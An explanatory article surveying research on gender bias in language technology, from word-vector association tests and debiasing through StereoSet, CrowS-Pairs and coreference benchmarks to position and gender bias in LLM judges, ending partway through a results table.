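# Gender bias in language technology, from word vectors to LLM evaluators

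## What gender bias means here, and what an LLM evaluator does

Gender bias in language technology is the tendency of software that reads or writes text to treat people differently according to their gender, or to favour stereotyped ideas of women and men. Research on it has grown quickly. Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, counted 83 papers from 2019 and 107 from 2020 in the venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics alone. Much of that work dealt with programs that translate text, label it or represent words as numbers. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are now also used to evaluate text. They mark essays, rank job applications, sort messages by urgency and score the answers of other models. An LLM used in any of these ways is called an LLM evaluator here.

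Suppose a teacher asks an LLM to mark an essay out of 100 with the name Emily at the top, and it gives 78. The teacher opens a new session, changes only the name to John, and gets 82. This one difference proves little, because an LLM often gives slightly different answers to the same request. But if several hundred essays scored higher on average with John's name than with Emily's, the name would be the likely cause.

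Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, ran a similar experiment, but asked for written feedback instead of marks. They gave 600 real student essays to six LLMs and told each model that the writer was John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school, or Alex at a mixed one. In three of the six models, the feedback for John and Emily differed by more than chance would explain. Teachers already use generative AI to assess student work; one in four had done so in a US survey the paper cites.

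### Gender cues in text

An LLM evaluator receives only text, so it can infer a person's gender only from gender cues, meaning anything in the text that signals a person's gender. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2019) sorts the cues in English into several kinds. Pronouns such as "she" refer to a particular person. Words such as "mother" and "Mrs." carry gender in their meaning, whether or not they refer to a real person. Other words signal gender only through readers' expectations. Many readers of the sentence "My cousin is a librarian" will picture a woman, although its grammar does not specify gender. To strip gender from Wikipedia passages, Cao and Daumé replaced "she" with "they", "sister" with "sibling" and first names with initials, and deleted "Mrs." They could not remove the expectations, since almost any word may carry one.

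First names are a convenient but imprecise cue to gender. Andrea is a man's name in Italian and a woman's in English, as Stańczak and Augenstein note, and many Chinese and Turkish first names are used for any gender. Hobbies and toys can also suggest a writer's gender. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, gave ten recent LLMs sentences that imitate a schoolchild's writing, such as "My favorit toy is my doll Molly!", and counterparts about things like a Superman action figure. They asked each model for the writer's name, age and gender, and the answers mostly followed the stereotype. Adult writing can contain such cues too. *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?* (2026) lists field, topic, method and the style of an abstract among the features that may correlate with an author's gender, so deleting the author's name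 does not remove every cue.

A cue can also be too artificial to reveal much. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) added a sentence to a prompt stating the "true identity" of the AI assistant behind one of two answers, for instance that it was female. The eight decision models they tested changed their verdicts about as often when the sentence mentioned a software engineer instead. Lukassen and colleagues warn against treating this result as evidence of fairness, since real texts show identity through names, dialect or topic rather than a label.

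Researchers describe these tests in terms of gender and make no claim about sex, which refers to physical traits such as chromosomes and genitalia. This is partly because an experimenter can change "he" to "she" in an essay and keep the rest constant, but can't edit the author's sex, which the LLM has no access to anyway. Bolzoni and Capraro say explicitly that they measure a social category, the gender a model attributes to a writer from the writer's words. A pronoun is also not enough to establish a person's gender. Cao and Daumé give the example of some men who perform in drag and go by "she" on stage and "he" off it.

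Language models tend to blur the distinction between sex and gender. Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025), in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, tested 16 models with openings such as "The person who has testosterone is" and measured the probability each model gave to "a man", "a woman" or "nonbinary" as the next words. Most models associated gender with bodily traits, and larger models did so more strongly.

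Most tests also allow only two genders. In *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022) found a two-gender model in 118 of the 126 papers in their earlier batch and 41 of the 50 in their later one. Among studies of languages other than English, 68% represent only male and female and 17% include nonbinary identities, according to *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025). *ProText* (2026), a dataset for measuring misgendering, still describes most work on gender bias as limited to two genders. Nearly all the figures in this field therefore come from comparing a female version of a text with a male one, and do not show how an evaluator treats a nonbinary person.

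### Three things called bias

In the example of Emily and John, bias means a different output for the same content. Experimenters test for it with a gender swap, changing only the gender cue and comparing the outputs. There are several ways to add up the differences, and in some of them opposite effects cancel. *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?* describes an experiment in which Pataranutaporn and colleagues attached different authors' names to the same 330 economics papers. Three LLMs rated the papers higher under the names of top male economists than under those of top female economists. Famous names also signal reputation, so the gap may not come from gender alone.

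Bias can also mean an error gap, a difference between groups in how often the system is wrong. For example, a program that sorts patients' messages might overlook more emergencies among women than among men. Measuring this gap requires knowing the right answers, but the two groups' texts don't have to be identical.

A stereotype preference is a different kind of bias. For example, when two stories differ only in a pronoun, the evaluator picks the one in which the nurse is a woman.

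An evaluator may show one of these three biases without another. An LLM that raises men's scores for engineering jobs and women's scores for nursing jobs by the same amount has a stereotype preference, but its average scores for women and men may be equal across all jobs. An LLM that never sees a name can still make more mistakes about women's work if women write more often on topics it judges inaccurately. A study that reports "no gender bias" has usually ruled out only one of the three.

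Researchers have not studied the three equally. Of the 176 papers Devinney and colleagues reviewed, 72 compared how often a system was right for women and for men, and 20 dealt with stereotypes. Six considered a system biased if its decisions depended on gender, which is the idea behind the gender swap.

The word "bias" also doesn't specify a direction. In Bolzoni and Capraro's schoolchild test, two of the ten models attributed stereotypically masculine sentences to girls more often than they attributed stereotypically feminine sentences to boys. Three models did the opposite, and five showed no clear difference.

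### Harm, and a complaint about definitions

Researchers commonly distinguish two kinds of harm. Allocational harm arises when a system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs. Representational harm arises when a system portrays a group less favourably, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. If an LLM marks Emily down, she may lose a place on a course, which is allocational harm. The feedback in the experiment by Du and colleagues is harder to classify. It tended towards suggestions ("you could explore") under male cues and orders ("you must") under female ones. No mark depended on this, but such differences may affect how capable a student feels.

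The two definitions come from *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020), a survey that is also the best-known criticism of the field. It reviewed 146 papers on bias in language systems and found that they often did not say what they meant by "bias". The papers applied the term to word representations, emotion detectors and filters for offensive comments, frequently without explaining which behaviour was harmful, to whom, or why. Of the 146 papers, 32% had no apparent ethical motivation, and many of these treated bias as a matter of system performance.

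The papers often did not measure the harms that motivated them. Thirty papers (21%) gave allocational harm as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Some justified studying stereotypes by suggesting that they might later affect résumé screening, but did not test any screening. Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to state the harm and the reasoning behind it, and to treat demeaning representation as a wrong in its own right. Devinney and colleagues found that "gender" was often as unclear as "bias", with about half the papers in each batch they read never making clear what they meant by it.

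LLM evaluators make part of this complaint easier to address. When an LLM's score helps decide who gets a grade or an interview, a researcher can measure the allocation directly instead of guessing at it from word associations.

### What goes into an evaluator and what comes out

LLM evaluators come in four main formats.

| Format | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | A question and two answers | The better answer, or a tie |
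| Single score | One text and the criteria for marking it | A number, for example from 1 to 10, often with reasons |
| Class label | One text and a fixed set of labels | One of the labels, such as "urgent" or "not urgent" |
| Reward-model score | A user's request and one response | A number, without reasons |

An LLM judge is an LLM prompted to compare two answers or to score one. People use LLM judges largely because human ratings are slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described both formats and found that GPT-4, then a leading model, agreed with human preferences in more than 80% of cases, about as often as people agreed with one another.

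In pairwise comparison, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, so comparing them all soon becomes impractical. Single scores avoid that problem, but they can miss small differences and may drift when the judge model changes. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) add in *Justice or Prejudice?* that context easily sways a score when the judge has no reference answer. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise comparison is central to collecting preferences, while marking against a rubric and giving feedback to students require single scores.

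The instructions can be very short. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample prompt for step-by-step reasoning followed by a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. For a class label, *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) gives the example of asking whether an article supports a sentence, with "Yes" and "No" as the permitted answers. The decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested are a recent variant that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. A typical LLM judge of 2026 costs 37 times as much to run as these models.

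A reward model is typically an LLM modified to output a single score instead of text and trained on human preferences. It scores the responses that another model writes during training, and the training procedure makes that model more likely to produce the kinds of response that score highly. If the reward model gives higher scores to responses about one gender, or to stereotyped responses, that bias can pass into a model with millions of users.

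### Position bias

In pairwise comparison, position bias can easily look like gender bias. Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer the option shown first, or last, whatever its quality. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two answers to the same question, and it preferred the first. When they swapped the order, it preferred the other answer. Over a set of deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict after a swap in 65% of cases, and an early version of Claude did so in under 24%.

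Newer judges vary widely in position bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and measured how far the share of wins for one position was from one half. The gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model for which one position won about 69% of the time. Repeating a comparison in the same order does not reveal this bias, since Qwen 3 8B was also among the most consistent judges on repeated pairs.

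Lukassen and colleagues found almost no position bias in five LLM judges from 2026. Changing the order altered at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond those that changed on simple repetition, compared with 37 and 21 in 100 for two judges from 2024. All eight of their decision models still had the bias. Some LLM judges of summaries have it too. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that changing the order reversed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts of four judges that had to pick a winner. The two results do not contradict each other, because the summary judges were different models and their figures include chance reversals, which Lukassen and colleagues subtract.

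An LLM evaluator can also favour the last position. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 cases in which Claude Haiku 4.5's choice between summaries depended on their order. The model chose the last summary in 794 of these cases and the first in one. Norman and colleagues measured only a slight position bias (0.041) in the same model on chat answers, so the bias seems to depend on the task as well as the judge.

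If the answer with a woman's name always comes first, a judge that tends to pick the first answer will appear to favor women. To prevent this, researchers usually either ask in both orders and count a win only when the same answer wins both times, or randomize the order across many pairs.

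## Gender associations in word vectors and language models

Before LLMs marked essays, researchers looked for gender bias in word vectors, the lists of numbers that language software used to represent words. Their tests measured which words the software associated with women and which with men. The tests didn't involve decisions about people, such as grading or hiring, so they can detect a stereotype preference at most. Researchers didn't systematically check whether such associations predict biased behaviour in a working system until several years later.

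### How a word becomes a vector

To calculate with words, a program represents each one as a list of numbers, called a word vector or word embedding. Training programs such as word2vec and GloVe produce these vectors from large collections of text. They record which words occur near each other and adjust the numbers until words used in similar surroundings have similar vectors. "Nurse" and "doctor" both appear near "hospital" and "patient", so their vectors end up close together. A typical vector contains 300 numbers, most of which have no meaning a person could name.

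The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. To compute it, multiply two vectors number by number, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The result is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, and the products of their matching components add up to 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96.

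Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "king" from "queen", so a program can solve the puzzle "man is to king as woman is to what?" by arithmetic alone.

### The he–she direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, applied this arithmetic to gender. They took word2vec vectors trained on Google News articles and subtracted "he" from "she". This gives a direction in the 300-dimensional space, and every word has a position along it. The occupations furthest towards "she" included homemaker, nurse, receptionist and librarian, while those furthest towards "he" included maestro, skipper, philosopher and captain.

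Ten US crowdworkers rated each occupation for gender stereotypes, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the occupations' positions on the he–she line. The occupations fell in much the same order (a correlation of 0.81) in a second set of vectors, which GloVe had produced from web pages, so the pattern was not limited to news articles or to word2vec.

Their second method generated analogies by searching for pairs of words, x and y, whose difference pointed in nearly the same direction as the difference between "she" and "he". The score for a pair was cos(she − he, x − y), or zero if x and y were more than a set distance apart, since very different words make poor analogies. Ten crowdworkers then judged each of the 150 best pairs. At least half of them found 72 pairs appropriate, such as queen–king, and 29 stereotyped, such as nurse–surgeon and sewing–carpentry.

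The analogy in the paper's title is weaker evidence than it looks. Standard analogy solvers exclude the words in the question from the possible answers, because otherwise they would often return one of them. A solver given "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" therefore cannot return "computer programmer". It must return another word, and the nearest was "homemaker". This problem does not affect the positions of the occupations on the he–she line.

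Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. They combined ten pairs, including she–he, woman–man and daughter–son, into a single gender direction, g, of length 1. From every word that should be neutral, they subtracted the part of its vector that lay along g:

w − (w · g) g

They then rescaled the remainder to length 1. In two dimensions, with g along the first axis, a word at (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0, 0.8) and then (0, 1). Words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", kept their gender. A further step adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that each neutral word was equally close to both. "Babysit", for example, had been much closer to "grandmother".

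After this correction, the share of stereotyped analogies among the top 150 fell from 19% to 6%. For "he is to doctor as she is to", the original vectors gave "nurse" and the corrected ones gave "physician". Scores on standard tests of vector quality hardly changed, so the correction did not appear to make the vectors less useful.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

At about the same time, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) proposed a more general measure, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, which infers people's associations from how quickly they sort words into categories. WEAT uses cosine similarity instead of reaction time.

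The test needs four lists of words. Two are target lists, X and Y, for example career words and family words. The other two are attribute lists, A and B, for example male words and female words. Each target word w gets an association score, which is its average similarity to the words in A minus its average similarity to the words in B:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

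A positive score means that the word is closer to the male list, and a negative score that it is closer to the female list. The effect size, d, compares the two target lists:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all words in X and Y

Suppose two career words score 0.10 and 0.14 and two family words score −0.08 and −0.12. The averages are 0.12 and −0.10, which differ by 0.22. The sample standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.129. Dividing 0.22 by 0.129 gives a d of about 1.70, which is a very large effect, since d cannot exceed 2.

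A permutation test then estimates how likely a difference this large would be by chance. It pools the target words, divides them into two equal lists in every possible way, and calculates the share of divisions that produce a difference at least as large as the original one. Four words allow only six divisions. Only the original division reaches the observed difference, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. Even a d of 1.70 is unconvincing with so few words. With eight words in each list, there are 12,870 divisions, and a large d is much less likely to occur by chance.

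Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text. In all three gender tests, the vectors showed the same associations that psychologists had found in people.

| Association tested | d in word vectors | d in people |
|---|---|---|
| Men with career, women with family | 1.81 | 0.72 (38,797 people) |
| Men with mathematics, women with arts | 1.06 | 0.82 (28,108 people) |
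| Men with science, women with arts | 1.24 | 1.47 (83 people) |

The two columns agree in direction, but Caliskan and colleagues point out that the effect sizes do not have the same interpretation, because the "subjects" of their test are words. The first row therefore does not show that the vectors are more than twice as biased as people.

They also calculated how strongly the word vectors for 50 occupations were associated with women, and compared this with the percentage of US workers in each job who were women in 2015. The correlation was 0.90. For names that both men and women use, such as Kelly and Jesse, the association with women correlated at 0.84 with the percentage of people with that name who were women in the 1990 census.

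Later work supports the link with employment. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) reports a significant correlation between gender associations in word vectors and women's share of occupations in every decade it examined. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) ranked occupations by their association with each gender, but found no clear difference between men's and women's names in how positive or negative their associations were. The gender bias in those vectors seems to have been more about occupations than about positive or negative feelings toward women and men.

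Whether these correlations count as "bias" depends on how they are used. A vector that places "nurse" near "woman" reflects the fact that most nurses are women, and a program could use it to estimate the make-up of a workforce. Using the same association to rank individual applicants for a nursing job would be unfair. Bolukbasi and colleagues accepted that gendered vectors might provide useful statistics in special cases, but recommended erring on the side of neutrality.

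WEAT's results depend on which words the researcher puts in the lists and on how common those words are in the training text. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises interpreting its results cautiously, citing a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues (2019) that the test systematically overestimates bias.

### What remained after the correction

Removing the gender direction was less effective than the analogies had suggested. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested the vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues had corrected. They selected the 500 words that had leaned most towards "she" before the correction and the 500 that had leaned most towards "he", excluding words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. A standard clustering program then sorted the 1,000 words into two groups using only their corrected vectors. The groups matched the words'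 original gender lean with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the correction. Random sorting would have given about 50%.

This is because the correction changed each word's distance from "he" and "she" but left most distances between neutral words almost unchanged. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "woman" than to "man", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which had also been closer to "woman" before the correction.

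Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier to predict whether words had leaned male or female before the correction. They trained it on 1,000 words with a strong original lean and tested it on 4,000 others. It was right for 88.9% of them using the corrected vectors, compared with 98.3% using the originals. Zhao and colleagues had a second method, which trained new vectors that stored gender in one removable number. This method did worse on the test, with the classifier still right for 96.5% of the words.

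A résumé classifier that learns from such vectors and past hiring decisions, for example, could favour men based on words that tend to go together in men's résumés, even if it gives "he" and "she" no weight. Gonen and Goldberg warned of this risk but did not build such a classifier to test it. Their experiments do show that a low score on a bias measure is poor evidence of success when the correction directly targeted that measure.

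### From words to sentences

Word2vec and GloVe give a word the same vector wherever it appears. Language models such as BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019) compute a new vector each time from the surrounding text, so researchers could no longer look up one fixed vector for "nurse" and measure its angle to the vector for "she".

The first solution was to put the words into sentences that add as little meaning as possible. *MABEL* (2022) explains that the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) inserts each word from the WEAT lists into a template such as "This is a …". The model turns each sentence into a vector, and the rest of the calculation is the same as in WEAT.

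*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019), which introduced SEAT, found many significant associations, but newer models appeared less biased than older ones. The paper cautioned against taking this difference at face value. Results changed unexpectedly with the choice of words and templates, which suggested that templates such as "This is a …" were not as neutral as they seemed. Cosine similarity may also be a poor measure of similarity in these models, in which case a low score would be weak evidence of low bias.

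### StereoSet

Later tests used probabilities instead of angles between vectors. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so a researcher can check whether a stereotyped sentence gets a higher probability than an unstereotyped one.

For *StereoSet*, Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020) paid US crowdworkers to write test items about gender, profession, race and religion. Each item has a context and three options. One gender item reads "Girls tend to be more … than boys", with the options "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated). In half of the items, the options are words or phrases that fill a gap in the context, and in the other half they are sentences that could follow it. Five other workers classified each item's options, and the item stayed in the dataset only if at least three agreed. Of the 16,995 items that remained, 2,022 concern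 gender.

StereoSet produces three scores. The language modelling score (lms) is the percentage of cases in which the model gives a meaningful option a higher probability than the unrelated one. A good model should approach 100. The stereotype score (ss) is the percentage of cases in which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than the anti-stereotype, and here the ideal is 50. The third score, icat, combines them:

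icat = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50

A perfect model gets 100, a model that always chooses the stereotype gets 0, and one that guesses at random gets 50. The unrelated option helps detect random guessing, which would look ideal on the stereotype score alone.

In results that are now dated, a combination of BERT and GPT-2 models had a language modelling score of 92.4 and a stereotype score of 63.9 on the gender items, for a combined score (icat) of 66.7. "Mother" produced one of the strongest preferences for stereotypes (77.8) and "grandfather" one of the weakest (52.8). Models that were better at predicting language also tended to have higher stereotype scores.

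A model can get a stereotype score of 50 either by having no preference on any item or by strongly favouring the stereotype on half of the items and the anti-stereotype on the other half. It is also debatable whether 50 is the ideal score. One item offers "delicious" and "disgusting" as descriptions of a chef's food, and a model with accurate information about chefs should prefer "delicious". Nadeem and colleagues acknowledged this problem and left it open.

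StereoSet has stayed in use longer than the models it was made for. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) describes it as foundational, and researchers have also used its items to test reward models.

### CrowS-Pairs

*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) is a similar test that uses pairs of sentences. Crowdworkers wrote a sentence about a disadvantaged group in the United States, then copied it and changed only the words that identified the group. In one pair, a sentence describes a discovery as something "you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and the other sentence replaces "female" with "male". The dataset has 1,508 pairs covering nine kinds of bias, including 262 about gender.

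The scoring has to deal with the fact that some words are simply more common than others. If a model rates a sentence about John as more probable than the same sentence about Shaniqua, the reason may be that "John" occurs more often in its training text. Nangia and colleagues therefore left the changed words in place and measured the probability of the words the two sentences share. Their program hides one shared word at a time, records the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the hidden word, and adds up the results:

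score(S) = sum of log P(u | all other words in S), over every shared word u

The final figure is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence scores higher, and the ideal is again 50. On the gender pairs, BERT scored 58.0, RoBERTa 57.3 and ALBERT 64.9. All three models date from 2018 and 2019 and were trained to fill in hidden words, so these figures too are of historical interest. They are also imprecise, because with 262 pairs a model that chose at random would often score several points above or below 50. The results for BERT and RoBERTa are only just beyond what chance would explain.

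This method cannot be applied directly to the models behind today's chatbots, which predict each word from the words before it. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers can score CrowS-Pairs on these models with ordinary log-probabilities, but Nangia and colleagues knew of no practical way to correct for word frequency in the same way on such models. The survey adds that short, isolated sentences cannot reveal biases that emerge over a longer text.

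### Faulty test items

Nangia and colleagues had asked crowdworkers to check samples from CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and the workers accepted 80% and 62% of the items respectively. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues audited both datasets, along with two tests of how programs interpret pronouns, and found many faulty items. Some items did not express a recognisable stereotype. Others compared groups that were not counterparts, or changed more than the group being compared. The audit also criticised the datasets for not making clear what counted as a stereotype, much as Blodgett's earlier survey had criticised the field's use of "bias".

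Such faults are easy to find in the sample items that Nangia and colleagues printed. One pair contrasts "mentally ill people" with "white people", although the counterpart of a mentally ill person is someone without a mental illness. Another changes "People from the Middle East" to "People from the Canada" and also "perfumes" to "perfume". A model could give the second sentence a lower probability because of its bad grammar.

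A score of 58 on such a dataset is therefore hard to interpret, because some of the 8 points above the ideal may come from stereotypes and some from defects in the sentences. Comparing two models on the same items doesn't solve the problem, since one model may be more sensitive to clumsy English.

### Whether associations predict biased applications

Even a flawless association test would not show whether the associations affect anyone. Bolukbasi and colleagues illustrated the danger with a hypothetical search engine that ranks John's web page above Mary's when someone looks for a computer science student, because the vector for "computer science" is closer to men's names. Much of the later work on correcting vectors assumed that associations affect people in similar ways.

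Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested the assumption that WEAT predicts bias in applications. They made many versions of the same word vectors, some with less gender bias than the original and some with more. They trained a system with each version, then measured the WEAT effect size of the vectors and the error gap of the system. Some systems did coreference resolution, which means deciding which person or thing a pronoun refers to, and others detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. If the assumption held, the error gap should have grown with the effect size.

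Across hundreds of trained models, bias measured in word vectors with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) did not reliably predict bias in the systems that used those vectors. The clearest exception was coreference with word2vec vectors, which showed a moderate positive correlation. This was also the most favourable case, because the coreference test and the WEAT word lists both used common occupations. The correlation disappeared with fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from fragments of the word. For Spanish hate speech against women, there was no positive correlation under any condition.

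The English hate speech systems showed inconsistent gender gaps even with unaltered vectors. Their detections were 10 percentage points more reliable for hate speech against men than against women with fastText, but 4 points less reliable with word2vec. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that researchers should measure bias in the application itself and not use WEAT to judge whether a correction has worked.

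Two later papers explain part of the result. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis, but took the words for the association test from the application test, so that both measured the same bias. The correlation was moderate to high for coreference, but there was still little or none for hate speech. Even for coreference, the association score could not replace a direct test, because vectors with a WEAT score of zero still left an accuracy difference of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

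*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) used a language model to re-examine a strong correlation that earlier work had found between an association measure and bias in applications. The earlier work had measured both on the same dataset. When the association measure used a different dataset, the correlation vanished (r² = 0.025). Together, the two papers suggest that an association score can predict bias in an application when both use much the same words, but that it generalises poorly to other words.

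All of this concerns older technology, but a recent experiment found a similar gap in current LLMs, for social class instead of gender. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) used Chilean surnames, some typical of the country's elite and some common. To measure association, the experiment had eight LLMs divide 100 points of probability among possible kinds of school or university for a person with a given surname. To measure decisions, it had the same models score invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, changing only the name between versions of a candidate.

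Seven of the eight models clearly associated the elite surnames with higher status. The difference from common surnames ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.4 Nano, which could have been chance, to 62 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. However, the surnames barely affected the candidates' scores. In five models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, the effect was small enough to count as practically zero under a limit set in advance, and the other three gave elite surnames no consistent advantage. Only Llama 4 Maverick, which had one of the weakest associations, showed a detectable advantage, and it was less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

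Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20 and not statistically significant, but eight models are too few to rule out a real connection. Gender may also work differently from class, since a first name or a pronoun is a far more familiar cue than a Chilean surname. Still, the experiment shows that a current LLM can show a strong stereotype about a name and score two otherwise identical candidates almost equally.

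## Bias in working systems: coreference, translation and trained classifiers

From 2018, researchers also tested finished systems. They gave each system sentences with known right answers and compared its errors on sentences about women and sentences about men. Unlike association tests, these tests count mistakes in the task the system performs.

### Coreference resolution

In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", the word "her" means the doctor. If it meant the nurse, it would grammatically have to be "herself". Replacing "her" with "him" changes the doctor's gender, but the pronoun still means the doctor. A coreference program that links "him" to the doctor but "her" to the nurse is relying on the stereotype instead of the grammar.

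Two teams independently built tests from sentences of this kind. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) introduced Winogender, whose sentences mention one worker and one other person. Winogender would replace the nurse with someone who has no relevant job, such as "the visitor" or just "someone", and include the sentence once each with "her", "him" and "them". In a companion sentence, the pronoun would refer to the other person instead of the doctor. The test has 720 sentences, covering 60 occupations with two sentences for each, two ways of naming the other person and three pronouns. Ten crowdworkers answered each one, and the majority chose the intended answer for 718.

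Rudinger and colleagues ran the test on three programs: one that followed hand-written rules, one statistical and one neural. The flip rate, the share of pairs in which changing only "he" to "she" changed the answer, was 68% for the rule-based program, 28% for the statistical one and 13% for the neural one. All three also linked "he" to the worker more often than they linked "she". The difference was large in the rule-based program (72% against 29%) and small in the neural one (87% against 80%).

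Coreference programs can exaggerate a gender imbalance in their data, as three of them did with the word "manager". Women made up 38.5% of US managers at the time, but only about 5% of mentions of managers were female in a word list that the programs drew on, compiled from web news. None of the three programs linked "she" to a manager in any sentence. A coreference program must choose one person or the other, so when its data strongly favors one choice, it can make that choice every time.

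Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in a paper also called *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, tested programs on sentences that each mention two jobs. Their test, WinoBias, has 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations and uses US labour statistics to define stereotypes. Women made up 38% of physicians and 90% of nurses, so "him" for a doctor is pro-stereotypical and "her" is anti-stereotypical, and the labels are reversed for a nurse. An unbiased program should do equally well on both kinds of sentence. The three programs tested scored an average of 21.1 points higher on the pro-stereotypical sentences, measured in F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed links and wrong ones.

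Part of the cause was OntoNotes, the collection of texts on which developers trained such programs. Over 80% of the people it referred to by a gendered pronoun were male, and mentions of men were more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title. Zhao and colleagues therefore made a second copy of the text with the genders reversed. They swapped words such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and replaced names with codes such as "E1" so that no name would contradict its new pronoun. They then retrained the neural program on both copies, using the corrected word vectors of Bolukbasi and colleagues.

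| Neural program on WinoBias (F1) | Pro-stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that need world knowledge, before | 74.9 | 47.7 | 27.2 |
| The same sentences, after | 62.4 | 60.3 | 2.1 |
| Sentences that grammar settles, before | 88.6 | 77.3 | 11.3 |
| The same sentences, after | 78.4 | 78.0 | 0.4 |

The gaps almost disappeared, and the score on ordinary OntoNotes text fell by less than one point. The program had lost a shortcut that gave right answers for male doctors and wrong ones for female doctors, but it had not become better at working out who a pronoun meant. Its average score on the sentences that need world knowledge was 61.3 both before and after.

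In preliminary tests, replacing names with codes reduced the largest gap only from 26.6 to 21.3 points, but adding the corrected vectors brought it down to 7.9. Gonen and Goldberg later showed that these vectors still contain much of their original gender information, so an incomplete correction can still help a particular system.

WinoBias sentences are harder than most real text. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the genders in ordinary OntoNotes passages, the neural program's score fell only slightly, from 66.4 to 65.9. Real passages often contain other clues about who a pronoun refers to, and programs seem to rely on stereotypes mainly when those clues are weak.

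Rudinger and colleagues warned that Winogender can reveal bias in a program but cannot prove there is none. *WinoPron* (2024) adds that Winogender treats different grammatical forms of a pronoun, such as "he" and "him", as equivalent. Programs do worse on object forms like "him", so some apparent bias may come from difficulty with grammar.

### Coreference in recent LLMs

Recent LLMs make far fewer coreference errors, but the gap remains. In *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight LLMs which of two people each WinoBias pronoun referred to. They collected ten answers per sentence, half with the options in reverse order to cancel position bias. In a separate test, the same models had to give a benefit or opportunity to either a man or a woman. The last column of the table shows the result as a score from −100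 (always the man) to 100 (always the woman).

| Model | Pro-stereotypical (% correct) | Anti-stereotypical (% correct) | Gap (points) | Preference for women in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0 | 59.8 | 29.2 | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.7 | 70.7 | 20.0 | 0.8 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 94.7 | 78.7 | 16.0 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 95.3 | 83.9 | 11.5 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 96.7 | 90.0 | 6.7 | 10.2 |

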